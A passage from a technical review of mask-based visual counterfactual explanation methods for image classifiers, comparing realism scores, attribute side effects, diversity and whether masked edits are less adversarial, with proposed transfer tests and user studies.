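CLEAR recomputes its region at every step from the Grad-CAM heatmap for the target class. It takes the top 5% of pixels for smile, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, keeps only the largest connected piece, and widens it by 4 pixels. This gives one compact region instead of scattered specks. But if the classifier responds to two separate places, such as two zebras in one photograph, CLEAR can edit only one at a time.

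The sampler shrinks the mask to the latent grid by averaging, so a cell on the border receives part of the guidance. Cells outside the region follow the unguided flow. After the last step, CLEAR decodes the latent image and replaces everything outside the final region with the factual image.

For smiles on CelebA-HQ, CLEAR flipped 99.6% of predictions and had an FID of 2.18, compared with 99.4% and 2.51 for MaskDiME. For age, it flipped every prediction and had an FID of 4.11, compared with 99.6% and 4.43 for MaskDiME. On the same graphics card, it was 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME. CLEAR improves more on speed than on FID, where the differences are small.

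The ImageNet results, for a ResNet50, are more mixed. RCSB's figures are for a region of 10%.

| Pair | Flip rate (%) | S3 | COUT | sFID | FID | FID, MaskDiME | FID, RCSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel, zebra | 99.9 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 31.3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 8.0 |
| Cougar, cheetah | 100.0 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 35.5 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 17.2 |
| Persian cat, Egyptian cat | 100.0 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 42.1 | 26.7 | 36.2 | 23.0 |

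CLEAR has a better FID than MaskDiME and ECED for every pair, although its lead over ECED's VGG-16 version is under 2 points for the cats and the big cats. RCSB is the most realistic by this measure, but its region was much smaller. CLEAR has a better FID than RCSB with a region of 30% for the cats and the big cats.

Zeng and colleagues removed or replaced one part of CLEAR at a time and measured the effect on smiles. The last column is the mean squared error outside the region.

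| Version | FID | Changed attributes (MNAC) | COUT | Flip rate (%) | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CLEAR | 2.18 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Whole force added | 4.47 | 2.16 | 0.71 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Opposing component removed | 3.66 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Region fixed at the start | 3.40 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 93.7 | 0 |
| No pasting before the classifier | 9.74 | 3.07 | 0.73 | 99.6 | 0 |
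| No mask on the latent grid | 6.42 | 2.48 | 0.58 | 92.8 | 0 |
| No pasting at the end | 3.52 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 99.6 | 0.011 |

Realism drops most when the classifier receives the whole decoded estimate instead of one with the original surroundings. Every part helps, but the result depends on careful tuning. Zeng and colleagues also tried ten other settings, changing one parameter each time, and none matched MaskDiME on both FID and flip rate. Doubling the steps to 40 worsened FID to 3.66, and starting at $t=0.8$ lowered the flip rate to 86.4%. In CLEAR's favour, the main experiments use the same settings for faces and ImageNet, apart from the region's size.

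### Flips and seams after pasting

CLEAR's guarantee about the pixels outside the region is useful only if the prediction stays flipped after the final pasting. The paper defines the counterfactual as the pasted image but does not explicitly say that the flip rate was measured on pasted images. It very likely was, because the zeros in the last column are possible only for pasted images. The flip rate for smiles is 99.6% with or without the final pasting, so the region's new content seems to be enough to flip the prediction for nearly all of these faces. The paper does not make this comparison for age or ImageNet.

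Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the pasted parts join smoothly, and they acknowledge that an error of zero outside the region does not measure the match at its edge. A mismatch there is plausible because CLEAR regenerates the background from the partly noisy starting image and, unlike ECED, does not blend in the original. The infill therefore forms next to a background slightly different from the one around it in the final image. Pasting improves FID from 3.52 to 2.18, which suggests that any seams are mild on average, but FID compares whole sets of images and might not reflect a faint line around a mouth.

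A seam could also help flip the prediction, because the images that guide the edit contain the same kind of pasted edge. To test this, a user could run CLEAR from the same noise without classifier guidance, paste the result into the final region of the guided edit, and check whether the classifier still predicts the original class.

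## Whether localized edits are easier to interpret

The six main methods all confine the edit to a region, but they differ in how they choose that region and how well they preserve the rest of the image.

| Method | Source of the mask | When the mask becomes final | Pixels outside the mask | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixel differences after a first edit | Before the refinement | Exact only with an extra paste at the end | Diffusion model on pixels |
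| FastDiME | Pixel differences during the edit | At the last step | Exact if sampling ends with a collage | Diffusion model on pixels |
| RCSB | User, segmentation model or attribution map | Before sampling | Meant to be exact, but the published algorithm doesn't enforce it | Schrödinger bridge on pixels |
| MaskDiME | Classifier's gradient for the target class | At the last step | Exact | Diffusion model on pixels |
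| ECED | Score-CAM heatmap for the original class | Before the edit | Approximate | Diffusion model on latent images |
| CLEAR | Grad-CAM heatmap for the target class | At the last step | Exact after the final paste | Flow matching on latent images |

Of these methods, only RCSB is designed to let a person pick the region before the edit begins, while the others produce the location of the edit as part of the result. Most of them also differ in their generator or guidance, so comparing their published scores rarely isolates the effect of the mask.

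A mask could help viewers by showing them where to look and leaving fewer changes to consider. The usual measurements cover only the number of changes and don't involve testing viewers.

### Fewer side effects, sometimes in unusual combinations

The usual measure of side effects in edits to faces is the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC). CelebA labels 40 attributes of each portrait, and a network trained on these labels can predict the attributes of the factual image and the counterfactual, so that the differences can be counted. An edit that adds a smile and also makes the person look older and blonder changes more attributes than one that only adds the smile. MNAC doesn't include changes to features without a label, such as a distorted pendant.

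CD measures whether attributes change in natural combinations. It compares how strongly each attribute's changes correlate with the target attribute's changes to how strongly the two attributes correlate in the training data, then adds up the differences. If smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.7 in the data but their changes have a correlation of only 0.2 in the edited faces, the pair adds 0.5 to CD. A method that widens the mouth without changing the cheeks can therefore have a low MNAC and a high CD.

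The table combines the figures that Guo et al. and Zeng et al. list for the two face datasets. Lower values are better throughout. DiME and LDCE-txt, the text-guided version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use no region mask.

| Method | CelebA-HQ smile, MNAC | CD | CelebA-HQ age, MNAC | CD | CelebA smile, MNAC | CD | CelebA age, MNAC | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
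| DiME | 2.63 | 1.82 | 2.10 | 4.29 | 3.72 | 2.30 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| LDCE-txt | 2.44 | 1.68 | 2.12 | 4.02 | – | – | – | – |
| ACE $\ell_1$ | 1.56 | 2.61 | 1.53 | 5.40 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 3.20 | 2.94 |
| ACE $\ell_2$ | 1.87 | 2.21 | 1.92 | 4.21 | 2.77 | 1.56 | 2.94 | 2.82 |
| FastDiME | – | – | – | – | 3.12 | 1.91 | 2.65 | 3.80 |
| RCSB | 1.22 | 3.22 | 1.47 | 5.16 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 2.14 | 3.63 |
| MaskDiME | 1.41 | 2.67 | 1.82 | 4.67 | 2.78 | 2.41 | 2.22 | 3.21 |
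| ECED | 1.32 | 5.08 | 0.84 | 4.93 | – | – | – | – |
| CLEAR | 1.30 | 2.28 | 1.38 | 4.94 | – | – | – | – |

For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the masked methods seem to do better on one measure and worse on the other. RCSB, MaskDiME and CLEAR change about half as many attributes as DiME, but their CD is 25% to 77% higher. ECED's CD is almost three times DiME's, but part of that gap may be because ECED explained a different face classifier. Guo and colleagues suggest that MaskDiME's higher CD may come from its local constraint. This is plausible because a real smile involves more of the face than a small mask lets the sampler change.

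The trade-off is weaker elsewhere. For age on CelebA-HQ, the CD of RCSB, MaskDiME and CLEAR is only 9% to 20% above DiME's, and the $\ell_2$ version of ACE is slightly better than DiME on both measures. For smiles on CelebA, FastDiME and both versions of ACE are better than DiME on both. Across the table's 22 comparisons between a masked method and DiME, the masked method changes fewer attributes in 21 but has a higher CD in only 15. RCSB has a higher CD than DiME in all four tasks. Masked methods therefore usually have fewer side effects, but whether they produce more unnatural combinations depends on the method and the task.

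Tests that add a mask to an otherwise unchanged method are better evidence of what the mask does. In ACE's ablation on CelebA, adding the mask lowered MNAC for both smile and age and raised CD only slightly. In MaskDiME's ablation, adding the masks roughly halved MNAC and lowered CD from 4.20 to 2.41. However, the attribute network may have counted some of the unmasked version's artefacts as changed attributes. The version with a fixed mask had a lower CD, 2.03, but a slightly higher MNAC.

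A high CD isn't necessarily bad for an explanation. If smiles and raised cheekbones nearly always occur together, an edit that changes only the mouth can show whether the mouth alone is enough to flip the classifier. A natural-looking edit couldn't show this because it would change the cheekbones too. But a viewer may wrongly conclude from the mouth-only edit that the classifier ignores cheekbones. The smile classifier that Jeanneret and colleagues tested with real photographs labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling.

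MNAC can also be too low. ECED's average for age is 0.84, which is below one even though age was the attribute it was supposed to change. This is unremarkable if MNAC counts only attributes other than the target, as Zeng and colleagues describe it. Guo and colleagues describe it as the number of modified attributes, without this exception. If the target counts, the attribute network detected no change, even in age, in at least 16% of the faces. A low MNAC would then partly reflect edits that affected the classifier but were hard to see. Papers that report MNAC should state whether it includes the target and how often the attribute network detected the intended change.

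### Why FID improves with a mask

The first term of the FID formula shows how untouched pixels improve the score. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of a factual image and $\phi(x')$ those of its counterfactual. With $N$ images in each set, the difference between the two means is

$$\mu_g - \mu_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\phi(x_i') - \phi(x_i)\right)$$

The mean term of FID measures the average shift that the edits cause. If a mask keeps 90% of every photograph, this shift will usually be small even when the infill looks wrong. Edits in opposite directions, such as smiles added to some faces and removed from others, can also cancel out in the average. The untouched pixels also lower the covariance term, since the edited set keeps most of the variety of the original photographs.

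In sFID, the counterfactuals come from one half of the dataset, $A$, and the real photographs from the other, $B$, so the difference between the means has two parts:

$$\mu_g^A - \mu_r^B = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\left(\phi(x_i') - \phi(x_i)\right) + \left(\mu_r^A - \mu_r^B\right)$$

The second part is the difference between two random sets of real photographs, which is present even when nothing is edited. A method that changed nothing would no longer score zero, but it would still score about as well as any method can, because its "counterfactuals" would be real photographs. sFID therefore removes the comparison of each image with itself but leaves most of the advantage of copying pixels.

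Chance differences between the halves also make the scores look more alike. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, DiME's FID is about seven times MaskDiME's (18.1 versus 2.51), but its sFID is only 1.5 times as high (27.7 versus 18.1). Most of MaskDiME's sFID probably comes from the difference between two small sets of real faces.

*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) shows in one test how much a mask can improve these scores without making an edit more meaningful. The method uses an autoencoder rather than a diffusion model. Its developers edited 100 images of zebras and sorrels, either pixel by pixel or in the autoencoder's latent space, with and without a mask. The masks in the table come from Integrated Gradients for pixel edits and from the gradients of a first edit for latent edits.

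| Edit | Mask | FID | sFID | S3 | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | 82.7 | 103.4 | 0.74 | 99 |
| Pixels | Yes | 26.8 | 68.9 | 0.97 | 95 |
| Latent | No | 70.1 | 87.9 | 0.74 | 100 |
| Latent | Yes | 48.6 | 78.5 | 0.95 | 99 |

For pixel edits, the mask lowered FID by 68% and sFID by 33%. Yet the developers say that editing in pixel space produces more artefacts and changes without semantic meaning, and they found many altered background pixels even with the mask. They considered the latent edits more meaningful, but the masked pixel edits have the best FID and sFID in the table, so neither measure matched their judgement. The individual scores are unreliable with only 100 images, and the autoencoder's reconstruction errors put the latent edits at a disadvantage.

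Guo and colleagues and Sobieski and colleagues both acknowledge that unmodified pixels may bias FID. One remedy would be to crop each counterfactual to its region and compare the crops with the same part of real images, such as mouths with mouths, so that the copied background no longer improves the score. This works for faces, where the parts line up, but less well for animals in arbitrary poses.

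### Less variety between runs

Repeated runs on one image usually differ less with a mask. In Guo and colleagues' test, the average perceptual distance between runs was 0.040 for MaskDiME, 0.214 for the unmasked DiME, and 0.017 for the $\ell_1$ version of ACE.

Guo and colleagues interpret the drop in diversity as a gain in precision. DiME often changes the background, which makes its explanations look more diverse than they are. On this reading, MaskDiME's lower score more faithfully measures how much the relevant features vary. But a mask can also prevent the sampler from finding a real alternative. In the cat photograph that Sobieski and colleagues edited, repeated runs confined to the snout would give a low diversity score and never show that changing the paws also leads to "tiger".

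Based on RCSB's figures, a third interpretation is that the score mostly reflects the size of the region. The table shows the average distance between two runs on 256 images per pair.

| Region (%) | Guidance scale | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Egyptian cat, Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.137 |

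The two larger regions use the same guidance, so they are the fairest comparison. When the region grows from 20% to 30% of the image, a factor of 1.5, the distance grows by a factor of 1.40 to 1.46. Diversity grows almost in proportion to the area the sampler may change, so a masked method will score lower on diversity than an unmasked one even if its infills vary just as much within the region.

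To tell whether a narrow explanation is precise or misses alternatives, researchers could measure the variation only inside the mask and list which visible features changed in each run. They could also exclude the first region and search again, as *SCE-LITE-HQ* does. If the second search fails with several seeds, the narrow explanation is probably close to complete.

### Tests with people

None of these measures shows whether people understand a classifier better after seeing an edit. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to identify the features the classifier relies on or to predict its decisions on new images.

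In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether 240 participants could identify which image attributes were relevant to a classifier. They generated synthetic images so that they could bias individual attributes, measure how relevant each one was to the classifier, and check participants' answers against those measurements. The baseline was a very simple explanation that let participants compare various images and the classifier's predictions for them.

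The baseline, which showed people ordinary images with their predictions, worked better than explanations based on concepts. Counterfactuals from an invertible neural network, a generator that can also run backwards from image to code, did about as well as the baseline overall, though they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. This is discouraging for counterfactuals, since generating edits takes far more effort than showing ordinary images. The study didn't compare masked edits with unmasked ones, so it doesn't show whether a mask would have helped.

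Most other user studies of counterfactuals are even less relevant to this question because they use tables of data, not images, and their results conflict, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022). In one study, counterfactuals helped people predict the outcomes of new cases better than causal explanations or no explanation did. In another, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's predictions compared with no explanation, and people followed the system's advice even when it was wrong. So a clear explanation may not improve people's judgement or stop them from trusting the system when they shouldn't.

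The published version of Sobieski and colleagues' paper adds two user studies on the general usefulness of region-constrained counterfactuals, the option of interacting with them, and what they reveal about misclassified images. However, a person may find a local edit useful and very clear but still draw the wrong conclusion about which feature mattered.

Researchers could isolate the benefit of a mask by combining the designs above. They would train a classifier with a known bias, as Sixt and colleagues did, and use the same generator to make edits with and without a mask. One group of people would see the masked edits, another the unmasked edits, and a third only unedited images with the classifier's predictions. Everyone would then name the features the classifier uses and predict its output for new images. Some of the planted biases should lie outside the masks, because otherwise the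 test would favour masked edits.

### Choosing the region and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Sobieski and colleagues argue that unconstrained counterfactuals make this bias more likely, because viewers can pick the change they expected to matter and overlook the rest.

This is a good argument for limiting the number of changes, but the bias can return when somebody chooses the region. A user who believes that the classifier recognises zebras by their heads will probably draw a mask around the head, and the prediction will probably flip. But random masks also flipped nearly nine in ten of these predictions in RCSB's tests. Even if the head were no more important than a random region, a user who tested it on ten photographs would see about nine flips and might take them as strong confirmation.

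The lemon edit in Sobieski and colleagues' paper could not have revealed whether the classifier depended on the table or the background. The edit was confined to a region chosen by a segmentation model that received the predicted class as its text prompt, which already assumed that the fruit mattered. The first version of the paper presented the edit as grounds for more trust in the classifier. The published version warns that without a known correct answer, it is difficult to verify a model's reasoning, even when the explanation seems intuitive.

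In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing diffusion model to make counterfactuals step by step. In an evaluation with people, they found a gap between human reasoning and the models' behaviour, so an edit that makes sense to a viewer may be a poor guide to what the classifier uses.

Using an attribution map to select the region keeps the user's preference out of that choice, but the user still has to interpret the result. If the selected cells are scattered, the user is free to decide what they have in common. A better safeguard is to write down the expected result before running the sampler and to include regions where edits should not flip the prediction if the hypothesis is right. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis could then describe the visible changes. If that person mentions a new eye colour where the user saw only a different beak, the edit supports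 more than one explanation, even though it stayed inside the head.

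## Whether localized edits are less adversarial

An edit that stays inside a bird's head can still be adversarial. It may flip the classifier through a faint pattern in the feathers that nobody would associate with the target class. *CounterFlow* expresses the difference between an adversarial example and a counterfactual as one extra condition. With $x$ the factual image, $y$ the target class, $f$ the predicted class and $d$ a distance between images, a counterfactual method should look for

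$$\min_{x'}\ d(x', x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x') = y \ \text{ and }\ q_y(x') \geq \varepsilon$$

where $q_y(x')$ is the probability density of $x'$ among real images of class $y$. Without the last condition, the search returns an adversarial example. A mask adds a different condition, that the pixels outside the region stay the same. This does nothing to make the infill more typical of the target class.

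### Mask, generator and guidance

The masked methods also have a generator and a guidance schedule, and either could make their edits less adversarial. The mask limits where the classifier's gradient can change the image. Denoising by the generator tends to remove patterns that are rare in real images, which restricts what the new content can look like. ACE relies on this when it passes every candidate through its denoising filter. The schedule sets how strongly the classifier guides each step and how much denoising follows the last strongly guided step.

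A high flip rate is no evidence that the generator prevents adversarial changes. When Sobieski and colleagues replaced RCSB's bridge with generators that made less realistic images, at least 96% of predictions still flipped.

### How a mask enlarges the smallest flip

The best argument for the mask is that it prevents tiny changes across the whole image from combining to change the classifier's prediction. With a mask, the same effect has to come from far fewer pixels.

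The increase is easy to calculate if the classifier is roughly linear near the factual image. Let $m$ be the original class's lead over the target class in the classifier's scores, and let $g$ be the gradient of the target's score minus the original's. A small change $\delta$ reduces the lead by $g \cdot \delta$, so it puts the target class ahead once $g \cdot \delta$ exceeds $m$. The shortest such change points along $g$ and has a length of $m / \lVert g \rVert$. With a mask $M$, only the gradient inside the region counts, and the shortest change $\delta_M$ has a length of $m / \lVert M \odot g \rVert$. If the region holds a share $p$ of the squared gradient norm, then

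$$p = \frac{\lVert M \odot g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}, \qquad \frac{\lVert \delta_M \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}$$

Suppose the region covers 10% of the image and holds a quarter of the squared gradient. The total size of the change doubles. Because the change also falls on a tenth as many pixels, its average size per edited pixel (the root mean square) rises by a factor of

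$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.1}} \approx 6.3$$

This makes the change easier to see, but it may still be invisible. If the unmasked change averaged 0.3 of 255 brightness levels, the masked one would average about 1.9, which most people would still miss. Even a visible change may not be meaningful, because the calculation covers only its size.

The protection also depends on how the method chooses the region. A random region covering 10% of the image holds about 10% of the squared gradient on average, so the change per edited pixel grows about tenfold. MaskDiME instead selects the pixels with the largest gradients. If the top 10% of pixels held 60% of the squared gradient, the total change would grow by only 29% and the change per pixel about fourfold. A gradient-ranked mask therefore offers roughly the least protection against faint changes of any region its size, because it selects the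 pixels where edits most easily change the classifier's output.

The same calculation makes it harder to interpret the high flip rates for random masks in RCSB's tests. For a random region covering 15% of the image, the smallest change that flips the prediction is only about 2.6 times as large in total as it is without a mask. The predictions might therefore have flipped even if the infills had no features of the target class. They might also have flipped because many parts of an animal indicate its species. The linear estimate can't show which explanation is right, and it becomes unreliable for large edits, such as replacing a zebra's coat.

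Attackers also confine changes to a region. An adversarial patch is a small image that makes a classifier give the wrong label when it is placed in a scene. Many patches are conspicuous, but a person can see exactly where one is and still learn little about how the classifier recognises objects in ordinary photographs. A generator makes a garish patch less likely, but it may turn the same signal into a plausible texture. The traffic-light colours that ACE added to buildings may be an example.

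### What the usual scores miss

In Guo and colleagues' ablation of MaskDiME, the version with strong guidance and no mask flipped every prediction and had the highest COUT, 0.96, but its images had visible artefacts. Zeng and colleagues' FiRe, which makes all its updates at one noise level, shows the same pattern with a different generator. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, FiRe without a mask had a higher COUT than the complete method (0.88 against 0.62) but a far worse FID (19.1 against 1.98). As in Khorram and Li's test of an ordinary attack, neither COUT nor the flip rate reveals the problem.

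FID detected the artefacts in both cases, but it can also fail. On MNIST, *CounterFlow* computes FID from the features of the classifier it explains, which it also uses in training. An edit that exploits the classifier's weaknesses could therefore improve the realism score as well. For colour images, *CounterFlow* computes FID with a separate network.

*CounterFlow* edits an image along a path from the factual image to the counterfactual. In most of the illustrated examples, the prediction flips early on this path, and the rest of the path makes the image look like a member of the target class. A method that stopped at the flip would have had the same flip rate, but its images would have been much less convincing.

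### Testing the flips on a second network

A more direct test is to run a second network on the edited image. If the first network's change in prediction depends on accidental details of its weights, the second will probably still predict the original label, but if the edit added a feature that both networks use, the second network's prediction should change too.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, ran this test on four methods. They trained the second network by distillation, which means that it learned to reproduce the first network's outputs, starting from different random weights. They then counted how many of the successful flips carried over to it:

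$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{\text{edits that flip both networks}}{\text{edits that flip the explained network}}$$

They call this the non-adversarial rate. Their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier through a diffusion model and pastes the original pixels back at every step. They tested the methods on portraits, on synthetic squares and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. They added a small copyright tag, correlated with smiling, to one set of portraits.

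Each cell in the table gives the percentage of flips that carried over, followed by the ordinary flip rate in brackets. Of the four methods, only DiME has no mask.

| Task and classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet18 | 91.0 (100.0) | 78.0 (100.0) | 98.0 (99.0) | 92.6 (81.0) |
| Blond hair, ResNet18 | 64.1 (92.0) | 52.3 (75.0) | 80.4 (51.0) | 97.8 (91.0) |
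| Smile with copyright tag, ResNet18 | 12.4 (88.5) | 14.8 (57.5) | 55.9 (34.0) | 100.0 (94.0) |
| Smile with copyright tag, vision transformer | 15.6 (90.0) | 10.7 (75.0) | 54.6 (59.0) | 63.9 (66.5) |
| Synthetic squares, ResNet18 | 28.4 (31.9) | 36.7 (24.0) | 100.0 (3.4) | 96.1 (100.0) |
| Tissue images, ResNet18 | 44.6 (93.0) | 60.0 (77.5) | 29.2 (56.5) | 100.0 (53.0) |

Edits can be adversarial even when the flip rate is high. With the copyright tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of the ResNet18's predictions, but only about one in eight of those flips carried over. On portraits without the tag, 91.0% of the flips carried over, so the result depends heavily on the classifier.

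The table provides little evidence that a mask prevents adversarial changes. FastDiME is the method most like DiME with a mask added, and its flips carried over more often than DiME's in three tasks and less often in the other three. The averages are almost equal, at 42.7% for DiME and 42.1% for FastDiME. ACE did better than DiME in five tasks, but it flipped very few predictions on the synthetic squares. Its lead could be due to its denoising filter as easily as to its mask. ACE's figures also vary between papers, and *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* reports a non-adversarial flip rate of only 11.5 for hair colour.

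Bender and colleagues also switched off parts of SCE one at a time on the synthetic squares. This is better evidence because it separates the effect of the mask from that of the generator.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate (%) | Flips that carried over (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| No mask and no penalty on pixel changes | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 |
| No smoothing of the classifier | 2.0 | 50.0 |

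More than half of the flips failed to carry over without the diffusion model, even with the mask in place. Nearly all carried over with the diffusion model but without the mask and the penalty. In this test, the diffusion model protected against adversarial changes and the mask contributed little. The version without smoothing flipped too few predictions for its second figure to mean much.

These results come from simple synthetic pictures, and the mask might have a larger effect in natural photographs. The test may also favour SCE, because its smoothed copy and the second network are both distilled from the classifier under study. But this should matter less when comparing versions of SCE that all use the smoothed copy.

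Masks showed no advantage in Ha and Bender's transfer test with a second, separately trained age regressor either, although the masked and unmasked methods also used different generators.

### Weaker guidance and earlier stopping

Sobieski and colleagues weaken RCSB's guidance in the last steps to avoid adversarial changes. Little denoising follows these steps, so a faint pattern added then is more likely to remain in the final image. RCSB's update gives the guidance the same weight as the current image. With a constant noise rate and equally long steps, this weight would be 0.99 at the first of 100 steps, 0.9 when ten steps remain and zero at the last. The guidance would therefore stay almost at full strength until near the end, although RCSB's actual noise schedule is not constant.

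Sobieski and colleagues compare this with applying Bayes' theorem exactly, which they believe would give the classifier the most influence at the end. Their formulas do not quite support that. The exact weight equals the noise variance of each step, which would be the same throughout if the noise rate and step length were constant. They give no transfer rates for the two versions, so it remains a plausible guess that the classifier's weaker influence at the end makes RCSB's edits less adversarial.

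In FiRe's ablation, changing the guidance lowered FID even with the same mask and generator. With FiRe's mask alone, FID for smiles was 3.97. Reducing the guidance as the target probability rose lowered it to 3.47, and stopping when that probability reached 0.85 lowered it to 1.98. The flip rate was 99.9% in all three versions. Zeng and colleagues conclude from their example pictures that a mask alone cannot prevent overly strong changes inside the region.

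Stopping early could also make a flip more fragile. Bender and colleagues argue that the smallest change that flips a classifier may exploit a local irregularity, even when the image looks realistic. An edit that stops at a probability of 0.85 may look cleaner than a stronger one but flip other networks less often. FiRe's flip rates can't rule this out, because they come from the classifier that guided the edits. Testing FiRe's edits on other classifiers, with and without early stopping, would show whether fewer artefacts also mean fewer adversarial flips.

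### Robust classifiers and CLIP

A robust classifier is trained to keep its prediction under small adversarial changes to the image. Faint noise rarely flips that prediction, so an edit that does flip it is more likely to contain visible features of the target class.

Sobieski and colleagues show RCSB's edits for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks and for a vision transformer trained to cope with corruptions such as blur and noise. Robustness to corruptions gives much less assurance against an attack than adversarial training does. The paper also shows edits for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with the class names. All these edits use a region covering 20% of the image and the same guidance settings.

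The examples show that RCSB can work on very different classifiers, but they are selected pictures without scores. On an attack-resistant ResNet50, RCSB's flip rate was a low 36.2% for zebras and sorrels. This might mean that many of its flips on ordinary classifiers are adversarial, or only that the settings were too weak for a classifier whose predictions are harder to change.

RCSB also made new edits for each classifier, so the pictures don't show whether an edit made for an ordinary ResNet50 would change the prediction of a robust one or of CLIP. Researchers could test this by running the other classifiers on the existing edits, which requires no new sampling and would be more informative than showing more successful examples.

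### Denoising the result and asking for new labels

Another test adds a little noise to the finished counterfactual, removes it with a diffusion model without classifier guidance, and checks whether the prediction stays flipped. This will probably erase a faint adversarial pattern but should leave a visible beak or coat. Researchers would also need to process real photographs of the target class in the same way, because denoising alone may change some predictions. ACE's edits have already passed through such a filter many times, so a fair test of ACE would need a different generator.

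In earlier ablations, ACE's refinement undid about a third of unmasked FastDiME's smile flips, while a second denoising with all the steps and no mask undid only about 6% of ACE's own. This suggests that FastDiME's flips are more fragile than ACE's, but the refinement also restored pixels outside a mask, which may explain some of the lost flips.

To test whether an edit added features of the target class, researchers could show people edited and unedited bird photographs in random order, without the classifier's predictions, and ask them to name the bird in each. If the classifier changes its answer from "jay" to "bulbul" but people still see a jay, the edit is either adversarial or based on a shortcut. A fair comparison of masked and unmasked edits would use the same generator and select edits with similar target-class probabilities, because stronger edits may be easier to recognise.

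A separate model can provide labels with less human effort. For the tissue images, Bender and colleagues biased a classifier by training it on data in which every malignant sample came from one hospital and every benign sample from another. They trained a second model on the full dataset, where this correlation is absent, to recognise both the tissue type and the hospital. Labels from such a model can show whether an edit changed the disease or the shortcut, in this case the hospital, which a plain flip rate cannot. The model may have its own weaknesses, so people still need to check a sample of its labels.

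They also measured how useful the edits are. A simulated user who knew the correct labels received the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data, and the classifier was retrained. The gain is the percentage of the classifier's errors that this removed. For the ResNet18 trained on portraits with the copyright tag, the gain was 3.0% with DiME's edits, 8.3% with FastDiME's, 37.8% with ACE's and 69.6% with SCE's. The four methods rank in the same order by the share of flips that carried over.

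On the synthetic squares, removing SCE's mask and pixel penalty lowered the gain from 93.4% to 68.7% but hardly changed the carry-over rate. Part of the drop could arise because SCE also uses pasting to make its counterfactuals differ from one another, though replacing just that mechanism with random variation lowered the gain only to 89.9%. Confinement and the penalty therefore seem to make an edit more useful for correcting a classifier even when they do little to make it less adversarial.

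### When only one classifier changes its answer

An explanation is supposed to describe one classifier. If only that classifier relies on a copyright tag, an accurate counterfactual will change the tag, but the edit won't flip the prediction of an independently trained classifier. Requiring every flip to transfer to other classifiers would therefore reject an explanation that reveals the kind of flaw the user wanted to find.

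Distillation partly answers this serious objection to testing only with independent classifiers. A distilled network is trained to reproduce the original's outputs, so it will probably also depend on the tag, but it is less likely to share an accidental sensitivity of the original's weights. Using a distilled network together with an independent classifier and labels from people helps separate the possible explanations for a flip.

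| Distilled copy flips | Independent classifier flips | People see the target class | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A meaningful feature that both classifiers use |
| Yes | Yes | No | A shared shortcut, or an adversarial change that transfers |
| Yes | No | No | A shortcut or quirk of the explained classifier |
| No | No | No | An adversarial change tied to that classifier's weights |

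These explanations are only probable, because adversarial changes often transfer between networks and a distilled copy can fail to reproduce a rare quirk of the original. The second row is the hardest to interpret, since independently trained classifiers often learn the same shortcuts from the same data.

An edit that fools only one classifier can also help repair it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a procedure in which an unbiased teacher corrects a biased classifier using counterfactuals. Some of these are false counterfactuals, which change the biased classifier's prediction even though the correct label stays the same. They often fall into groups that are rare in the training data, such as smiling people without the tag, so adding them with correct labels makes the data more balanced.

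Even a purely adversarial edit reveals a real fact about a classifier, which may matter to someone defending it against attacks, but it doesn't show which visible features decide the classifier's predictions on ordinary photographs. When an edit changes one classifier's prediction but not those of others, a user can test whether it shows a genuine quirk by naming the visible change, making it in new photographs without using the classifier's gradient, and running the same classifier again. Jeanneret and colleagues did this with a frown and red make-up, and Ha and Bender with painted glasses. If the prediction changes repeatedly, the quirk is real, even if no other classifier shares it. If nobody can name the change, or if only the original pixels change the prediction, the edit is probably adversarial, even if it is confined to a small region.

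## What a mask hides about image-wide colour and texture

Sobieski and colleagues edited a photograph of a tench, an olive-green freshwater fish, until the classifier labelled it a goldfish, which is usually orange. They describe this edit, and another that turned mashed potato into cauliflower, as changes of colour and texture. The mask didn't hinder either edit because the colour and texture belonged to an object inside the region.

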